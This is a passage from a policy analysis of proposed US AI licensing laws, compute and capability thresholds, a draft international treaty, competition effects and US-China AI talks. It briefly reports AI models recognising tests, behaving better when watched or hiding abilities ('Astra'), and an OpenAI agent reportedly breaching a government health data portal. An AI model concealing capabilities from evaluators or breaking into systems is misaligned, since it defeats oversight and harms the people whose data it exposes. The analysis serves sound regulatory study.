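*Loper Bright* (2024) matters most when Congress hasn't clearly said who defines a term. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of "small electric motor", a phrase in an energy-efficiency law. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that the phrase covered motors from a quarter of a horsepower up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a judge would choose the reading that seemed more faithful to the statute, and could do the same with "most domains", which is at least as open to argument as "small".

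Justice Elena Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would play "a commanding role" in deciding what rules constrain AI. The Institute for Law & AI thinks she probably exaggerated, because Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. But the instruction has to be broad enough. If a statute let the AI department change only the number of training operations in the definition, it might be unable to respond to a model that became dangerous for some other reason.

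An instruction can also be too broad. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency, so it has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Courts have accepted very vague principles, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down laws only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for a stricter test that would leave agencies only the details. The Court kept the easier test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a program that subsidizes phone and internet service. Congress must still give more guidance when it grants more power, such as the power to stop a whole industry's most valuable work.

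The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an old provision about power-plant pollution did not let the EPA push the country from coal to cleaner energy. If Congress told the Commerce Department to "promote the safe development of AI", and the department used that phrase to forbid all training above 10^25 operations, the department would very likely lose in court. The Sanders-Casar bill is safer on this point because Congress would order the pause itself.

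A careful statute would name the harms, list the evidence that the agency must consider, and expressly let the agency define which models are covered and update that definition. It should also set starting thresholds, so that officials cannot defeat the law by failing to write a rule. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency replace its compute thresholds from 2027 but kept the old ones in force if the agency did nothing.

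### Training compute as the threshold

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that compute is easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also automatically exempts small developers. Before training starts, a company already knows roughly how much compute it will use. No other common threshold can be applied that early, which is why pauses and training bans depend on compute.

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep learning to get the same capabilities from less computation. If a dangerous capability requires 10^26 operations today and that requirement falls by a factor of three every year, it will drop below a threshold of 10^25 operations in about 2.1 years.

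*t* = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of the yearly improvement that range from 3 times to 60 times. The highest figure may not describe a lasting trend, but even a moderately faster rate makes a large difference.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below 10^25 after | Below 10^24 after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
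| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

If an agency took two years to lower a threshold, developers would need only a ninth as much compute by the time the new rule appeared, even at the slowest of these rates. Lowering the threshold also works only while regulators can find the computers. *The Closing Window* warns that a single consumer graphics chip could eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A compute limit would then be nearly impossible to enforce.

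The same fixed threshold can burden harmless models as well as miss dangerous ones, because it catches more and more ordinary models as large training runs become cheaper. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Training compute also excludes inference, the computing a model does when it answers. A capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). None of the existing compute thresholds it reviews places any duty on inference. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could reason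 before answering. It beat many larger models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the two kinds of compute together on a logarithmic scale.

score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If the weights *a* and *b* were equal, a hundred times more inference would make up for a hundred times less training. Counting both training and inference describes a model's abilities better, but it is harder to use in a law. Customers often decide how long a model works on a problem, so before release a regulator would have to guess how much inference it would use.

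Even counting training compute takes some judgment. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to produce artificial training data, or a run that fails and has to restart. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If states answered differently, the same model could be above the threshold in California and below it in New York. A company near the threshold would have a strong incentive to choose the counting method that favored it.

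Outsiders can't check how the compute thresholds apply to the most important models, because no compute estimates are public for the closed frontier models of 2026, including Astra. A regulator would need the power to demand training records. Otherwise, it would have to rely on a company's own claims to decide whether the law covered that company.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is a good argument against relying on thresholds alone. But *Beyond Training* finds them useful for deciding which models need a closer look, and nobody has proposed a better way to do that before training starts.

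### A draft treaty with much lower caps

A compute limit lasts longer if it is initially set well below the dangerous level. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI takes this approach.

| Training operations | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Legal with prior approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
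| Less than 10^22 | Legal without approval |

The main cap is a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold and a hundredth of the Hawley-Blumenthal one. It would have prevented DeepSeek from training its V3 model, which took about 3×10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose it because they don't expect models below it to be dangerous with current methods, and because it leaves room for methods to improve. They compare it with the 1922 naval treaty that made the great powers scrap existing warships.

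The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, much like the second part of the Sanders-Casar definition. But officials would rarely have to apply this definition, because the treaty would presume that any developer who exceeded its numerical caps without authorization was trying to build superintelligence. A company could not defend itself by arguing about domains.

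The United States and China would control the caps on training compute. A technical body's director-general could change a cap immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Inspectors from both countries would also have to give written approval for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Caps could change much faster than under American rulemaking, but either government could block a change or a company's project for reasons unrelated to safety.

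Small groups could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored data centers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume the chips run at half their maximum speed with low-precision arithmetic, which together gives about 1.58×10^16 operations a second.

10^22 ÷ (1.58×10^16) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Sixteen chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues call somewhat impractical. Their figures are correct, but the same chips could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on retraining existing models in about 73 days, so a group willing to break the treaty could do so without a monitored data center.

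Better methods would also make the other caps easier to get around. If methods became three times as efficient in a year, the chips could produce in eight months what used to take them two years. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes advanced AI more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because people can develop ideas without a data center.

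### Capability as the threshold

Capability is closer than compute to what legislators fear. The Institute for Law & AI describes compute as a stand-in for capability, which is a stand-in for risk, and each extra step makes a law more likely to fail at its purpose. A capability threshold would cover a dangerous model even if its developer used little compute.

Someone then has to choose the test. If a law drew the line at 90% on ARC-AGI-3, the same model, Astra, would be below it with one harness and above it with the other. Developers would argue for the first harness and their critics for the second. Both would have a point, because the better choice depends on whether the law is about what a model does by itself or what people can get it to do with good tools.

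Models can also recognize tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test, or hides an ability as Astra can, would pass a test it should fail. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but the Hugging Face break-in shows the danger of connecting them to the real world.

Some abilities appear only after evaluators have finished testing a model. In 2022, researchers raised an OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%, without retraining it, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions. A safety test run a week earlier would have badly underestimated the model's abilities.

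Capability thresholds also come too late to govern training, because a developer that has to stop when it discovers a dangerous ability already has the dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

The Institute for Law & AI describes another option, which is to regulate models that officials don't yet understand. American chemical law does something similar by treating any substance missing from the EPA's list as new. A new kind of AI model would face strict rules only until regulators knew what it could do. This would put the most scrutiny on the models regulators understand least, but a model they understand can still be dangerous. They might know, for example, that it could help someone build a biological weapon.

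### Company size as the threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers, such as those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute, instead of particular models. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. A law that covers a whole company can apply to its internal models, its protection of trade secrets and its defenses against sabotage by its own staff. It also doesn't need a new definition every time developers change how they build models.

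The obvious problem with size thresholds is that a small company can have a strong model. Further training typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^24 to make it better at hacking. With the chips and speeds in the draft treaty, the extra training would take about 280,000 chip-hours, or roughly $560,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The startup would be far below all the size thresholds, but a law could cover it separately for modifying a large model, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does.

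Revenue is a particularly weak measure. By 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion but had no product to sell. The FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so a company like Safe Superintelligence could stay exempt while working on what most worries the bill's supporters. Spending is a better measure because a company has to spend the money before it has the model.

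Size thresholds also produce false alarms. A large online retailer might spend heavily on AI that predicts demand for shoes. If its size alone triggered the law, it would have to prepare for catastrophes that its software couldn't cause.

### Combining the thresholds

Most drafters combine several measures, and joining them with "and" rather than "or" can greatly narrow which models a law covers. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with similar performance, which was meant to catch more efficient models later on. After objections that the bill would hurt innovation, the final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. This exempted cheaper models, including any dangerous ones.

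New York made a similar choice. According to Maldonado, the original RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model. Legislators removed that provision in March 2026 to match California's language, which made the two states' laws more uniform but New York's easier to avoid.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose developers release 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 8 of the dangerous models and 40 of the harmless ones. A capability test also flags 8 of the dangerous models, but only 9 of the harmless ones. The two methods' errors are independent.

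| Rule | Dangerous models caught, on average | Harmless models caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and capability | 6.4 of 10 | 4 of 90 |
| Compute or capability | 9.6 of 10 | 45 of 90 |

The actual numbers are unknown. The mistakes would probably not be independent, because a developer trying to avoid the law might both use less compute and train its model to do badly on tests.

A rule that applies strict duties only to models that exceed a compute threshold and then fail capability tests is an "and" rule. It saves the government money on testing small models, but leaves dangerous models below the threshold untested. The EU reduces this problem by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold. ARI would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. The regulator would have to review the compute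 number on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a workable definition based on capability.

ARI also proposes an emergency power for dangers that the standards miss. Senior officials could halt a model's development or use at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This power would reduce the harm from a dangerous model that the standards missed without giving officials a permanent veto, but only if someone noticed the danger in time.

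| Design | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Ordinary models, as large training runs become cheap | Efficient models and those that gain abilities from inference |
| Very low compute cap | Most new general-purpose models | Models from secret training or much better methods |
| Capability tests | Models that a poor test overrates | Models that hide abilities, and dangers during training |
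| Company size | Large companies with modest models | Small or new companies with strong models |
| Compute trigger, then capability tests | Few | Dangerous models below the trigger or with hidden abilities |
| Compute or capability | Many | Models that escape both measures |

Whether a definition should require all of its criteria ("and") or just one ("or") depends on the consequences for developers whose models meet it. If a developer only has to file a report, a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work, so "or" makes sense. If the developer's executives could go to prison, "and" is fairer. The Sanders-Casar bill joins the two parts of its superintelligence definition with "or" and sets a maximum sentence of 20 years. That choice is defensible only if missing one superintelligence would be far worse than wrongly banning many lesser systems, as its sponsors believe.

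## What licensing would do to competition between developers

A licensing law could favor some AI developers over others through compliance costs, delays before release, a pause that keeps the current leaders ahead, or rules that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) cannot follow.

The Sanders-Casar bill is no longer the only one that would require approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The paper compares it with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

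### Fixed compliance costs

A fixed cost is the same however much a company sells, so it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A flat charge of $1 million a day, the minimum fine in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would have this effect, although a company that obeyed the law wouldn't pay the fine.

$1,000,000 × 365 = $365 million a year

In May 2026, Anthropic stated an annual run rate of $47 billion, which is its current revenue projected over a full year.

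| Annual revenue | $365 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $47 billion (Anthropic, May 2026) | 0.8% |
| $5 billion | 7.3% |
| $500 million | 73% |
| $50 million | 730% |

The charge would barely affect Anthropic, while the company with $500 million in revenue would probably leave the market or sell itself to a larger company.

Actual compliance would probably cost much less. If each adequacy assessment under the FRONTIER Act cost $5 million and a developer needed two a year, the $10 million total would be 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue and 2% of the smaller company's. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the price of chips would still keep out far more startups than the price of audits. The companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to hire auditors. A license as expensive as a nuclear one would be a much bigger barrier, since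 NuScale spent more than $500 million on its first application.

Supporters of licensing reply that thresholds exempt small companies, as in the AI Kill Switch Act from Democratic Representative Ted Lieu of California and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it applies to companies that offer such a system to others only if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A startup with a few million dollars in sales would not face the bill's penalties, which reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

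A threshold can also discourage growth. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French labor rules that apply to companies with 50 or more workers and found an unusually large number of companies just below that size. An AI company near $500 million in revenue might similarly delay a new product, or accept a buyout offer from a larger company that already has compliance staff.

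Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan has no such exemption. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and a new authority would charter the smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each company would need board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, a requirement that a startup with five employees would struggle to meet.

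The same plan would be hard on the largest companies because it would forbid any company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Google would presumably have to separate its Gemini models from its data centers. Independent developers might then get computing power on fairer terms. But the framework doesn't define "AI company", so its effect on any particular business is uncertain.

### Delay before release

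For a large developer, waiting for a license would usually cost more than applying for one. Suppose a new model would increase the revenue of a $47 billion company by 10%, and a review delays the model's release by six months.

$47 billion × 10% × 0.5 years = $2.35 billion

That is more than six years of the $1 million daily charge. A startup would lose less money but might not survive the wait. One with enough cash for a year would spend half of it during a six-month review, before making its first sale.

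Delay also helps competitors who don't have to wait. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a closed model is ready at month 0, its open-weight competitor is ready at month 4, and each review takes six months.

| Who waits for a license | Closed model released | Comparable open model released | Closed developer's lead |
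|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| The closed developer, while open developers work independently | Month 6 | Month 4 | 2 months behind |
| The closed developer, while open developers wait to copy its model | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Both | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |

If only closed developers need licenses, the effect on competition depends on how much open developers copy from them. Open developers do their own research, but they also learn from closed models, sometimes by training on those models' answers. Let *s* be the share of the closed developers' licensing delay that passes on to open developers.

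lead in months = 4 − 6 × (1 − *s*)

The lead disappears when *s* is one-third, that is, when a six-month review slows the open developers by two months. Nobody has measured *s* well. The four-month figure is also an average that depends on which tests Epoch uses, and an open model that matches a closed one on those tests may be worse at ordinary work.

A 30-day review, as in Trump's voluntary program, would leave the closed developer about three months ahead even if its competitors copied nothing. So the length of the review affects competition more than whether it is legally called a license.

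If the law required approval only for public release, OpenAI's engineers could write code with a model before startups could buy it. SAFE would reduce this advantage because government evaluators would also test models before internal use.

Medical devices provide some evidence on which companies a slow review hurts most. Ariel Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the first company with a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for Food and Drug Administration approval than later companies with the same type. Small companies were less likely to be first, which is consistent with the delay being harder for them to bear. The agency approved devices substantially faster once it had published objective guidelines.

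An AI department might likewise spend the most time reviewing the first model with a new ability and approve similar models more quickly. That would favor companies that follow closely behind the leader, as long as they could afford to wait. Stern's result also suggests that a new department could shorten reviews by publishing its tests, though developers might then train their models to pass those tests.

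### A pause and the current ranking

The Sanders-Casar pause would benefit developers that already have a strong model. A new company could not train a model with 10^25 operations or more, but OpenAI could keep selling Astra if the bans did not cover it. A startup that had rented thousands of chips for its first big training run would have to keep paying for them, while OpenAI could use its chips to serve customers.

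This advantage would shrink over time because developers could keep improving their methods with smaller models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year, a model trained just below the limit two and a half years from now could match one that would need about 16 times as much compute today.

10^25 × 3^2.5 ≈ 1.6×10^26 operations

That is probably still less than xAI used for Grok 3. A long pause would therefore let followers catch up with some of the leaders' older models, but might not let them reach the best ones. The leaders could use the same improvements in their own smaller models.

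SAFE would allow a more flexible slowdown. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing them. Suppose one developer scores 100 on some index and another scores 80, and the regulator lets both improve by 20% a year. After a year they score 120 and 96, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 24. A common ceiling of 120 would still let the second developer catch up. If Congress wants a slowdown that doesn't protect the leader, a common ceiling is a better choice than a limit on growth rates.

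The airline industry shows how long licensing can protect established companies from new competitors. In 1938, Congress required airlines to get federal permission for interstate routes and gave existing airlines permission for the routes they already flew. A Senate subcommittee later found that the Civil Aeronautics Board had granted none of the 79 applications that companies filed to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974. Airlines that flew only within Texas or California, where the board had no authority, charged much lower fares. Congress ended the system in 1978.

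The board's job was partly to decide whether the public needed another airline, a separate question from whether a plane is safe. An AI department would be less likely to repeat this history if the law required it to license every applicant that met the safety rules, as aviation law does for plane designs.

### Open-weight models

A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor customers, cut off the ones who misuse it and switch the model off, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up all three abilities. If a license required any of them, no open-weight model could qualify.

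The Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to remain able to stop their systems. But a developer that gives away its models' weights may earn less than $500 million from them, so the bill might exempt the models that are hardest to stop. A cloud company that earned more than that by selling access to an open model could be covered, but it could shut down only its own copies.

Approval before publication is a more workable rule. The regulator could train away the model's refusals, as anyone with the weights could, and then test the resulting model. This would be stricter than the standard OpenAI applied to Astra, which relied partly on filters and monitoring. The stricter test is fair because those protections don't come with downloaded weights. The EU's AI Act similarly excuses open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

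Developers of closed models would gain from strict rules on open weights because free models limit what they can charge. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) analyzed usage and prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Closed models cost about six times as much to use on average but had about 80% of the usage. Customers evidently value something besides price, so losing open models would hurt some users much more than others. For example, a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers might have no good substitute.

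In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open models without restricting them yet, because it had too little evidence that restrictions were needed. Open models were much weaker then. If the four-month lag applies to Astra's September release, someone will publish an open model of similar ability around January 2027. That model might be worse at hacking than at the tests Epoch uses. If it isn't, OpenAI's limits on who can use Astra for advanced cyber work will protect people for only a few months.

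American licensing could not by itself keep Americans from using unlicensed open models, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. Congress could forbid American cloud companies from offering unlicensed models, and most would obey, but individuals could still download them from foreign websites. A rule that applied only to American developers would mostly replace American open models with Chinese ones.

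### What Europe's data-protection law did to small companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied example of a technology law that may have driven small companies out of a market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It also used a model of the market to estimate that the law reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so some of those that never appeared would have become popular.

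The study depends heavily on timing, so other changes in the app store during the same period may explain part of the drop. The estimate for consumers is less certain than the counts because it requires assumptions about apps that nobody made.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside companies for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these companies for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, which raised market concentration by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

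These results are a good reason to worry about Jayapal's charter, which, like the GDPR, would cover small companies. They are weak evidence about the number of frontier developers. An app may cost a few thousand dollars to make, and its author may abandon it rather than read a privacy law, whereas the five to ten American companies at the frontier have spent billions and would not leave the market to avoid an audit.

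Johnson and colleagues' result could still apply to companies that a threshold exempts from licensing. Websites seem to have preferred large suppliers partly because they considered them legally safer. A bank might similarly buy only from licensed AI developers, even if the law let it use unlicensed ones. A small developer should therefore be able to apply for a license voluntarily, at a fee it can afford.

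### Do the leading developers want barriers to entry?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. He found, for example, that states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where they were a greater threat to the railroads.

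Critics made the same charge against OpenAI after Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023. He proposed an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, so it would already have had a leading product on sale when it first needed a license. Altman had already addressed part of this criticism when he asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source developers.

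OpenAI's later lobbying is hard to explain as simply an effort to create barriers for competitors. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have applied only to very expensive models. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before AI releases would be "disastrous". On September 9, 2026, OpenAI changed direction again and called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

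A company that mainly wanted to keep out competitors would probably have supported SB 1047. OpenAI's record looks more like an effort to get a single national law that it can influence. Such a law can also lead to regulatory capture, because OpenAI would help choose the tests and might choose ones it already passes.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different position on September 15, 2026, implying that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta has commercial reasons for this view, since a slowdown would make it harder to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Self-interest can explain either position, so a company's motives are a poor guide to whether a rule is good.

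The Commerce Department's chip licenses are a recent example of how a company can influence a licensing agency. American companies need federal permission to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues. The approved buyers and server makers included companies with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

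Lau and colleagues also describe a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

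None of this proves that Nvidia controls the Commerce Department. But the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would all give the department power over AI developers, who would then have as much reason to lobby it as Nvidia did. Thresholds would exempt small companies but would not prevent larger ones from gaining undue influence. Congress could make such influence easier to notice by requiring the department to publicly disclose its meetings with developers and its reasons for each license.

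### Would a ban hand the lead to China?

President Trump's case against restrictions is that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. If a ban applied only to American companies, a Chinese company could build the first superintelligence, and Americans would face the danger without any control over it.

Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models gives a rough idea of what a long pause could do, since most of the best open models are Chinese. Suppose the United States is four months ahead, American progress stops for two and a half years, and China continues at its present speed.

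4 − 30 = −26 months

A 30-month pause would leave the United States more than two years behind China. For the United States to keep any lead, the pause would have to slow China by at least 26 of the 30 months, or 87%. This estimate overstates the loss, because American companies could still improve models below 10^25 operations and China benefits from copying American work. In the spring of 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. If that is right, China would progress more slowly with less to steal, but expecting it to slow by 87% would be very optimistic.

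Licensing alone would affect competition much less than a pause would. China already makes companies register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Its internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the requirement has not prevented competition. The review concentrates on political content and doesn't control who may train a large model, so it is much narrower than the Sanders-Casar plan.

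Supporters of a ban can answer that China depends on chips the United States can restrict. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy with a license was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, and that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centers.

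The strength of the restrictions depends on which licenses the department grants. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, which do about 10^15 operations a second, and ran at 40% of their maximum speed, together they would do about 6 × 10^19 operations a second.

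10^26 ÷ (150,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days

One Chinese company could then train a model at ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold in less than three weeks. None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

Trump now says he would accept selling China no chips at all, but he also warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has a point in the long run, but a delay of several years could still cover the whole pause. The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

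### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A joint limit would answer the China argument better than chip controls would, because neither country would have to stop alone. By early December 2026, the two governments had begun to talk but had not announced any limit on training or releasing models.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At the time, Bessent described the aim as a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, TAG24 reported. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

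The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue there would cover testing practices, human control and the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterward he said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden about nuclear weapons. It limits how armies use AI but does not restrict what companies may build.

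Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. That was a notable change for a president who had called international control a globalist scheme, but he gave no details or timetable, KJZZ reported. Xi's public position was that the two countries should cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is state-run, so this shows what Beijing wants people to hear and not necessarily what it would sign. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

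Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In his view, a country that expects to take the lead has little reason to accept a limit now.

Chip controls also complicate the talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November 16 rule, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained open after Shenzhen. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but China could then train larger models if it later broke the agreement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested discussing chips in separate meetings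 to improve the atmosphere. That might help the two sides agree on incident reports, but it would be hard to negotiate a limit on training without discussing chips.

Even the incident channel requires new domestic rules. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. He said one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. US federal law imposes no general duty to report such a break-in, so Washington might have nothing to send unless the company volunteered the information.
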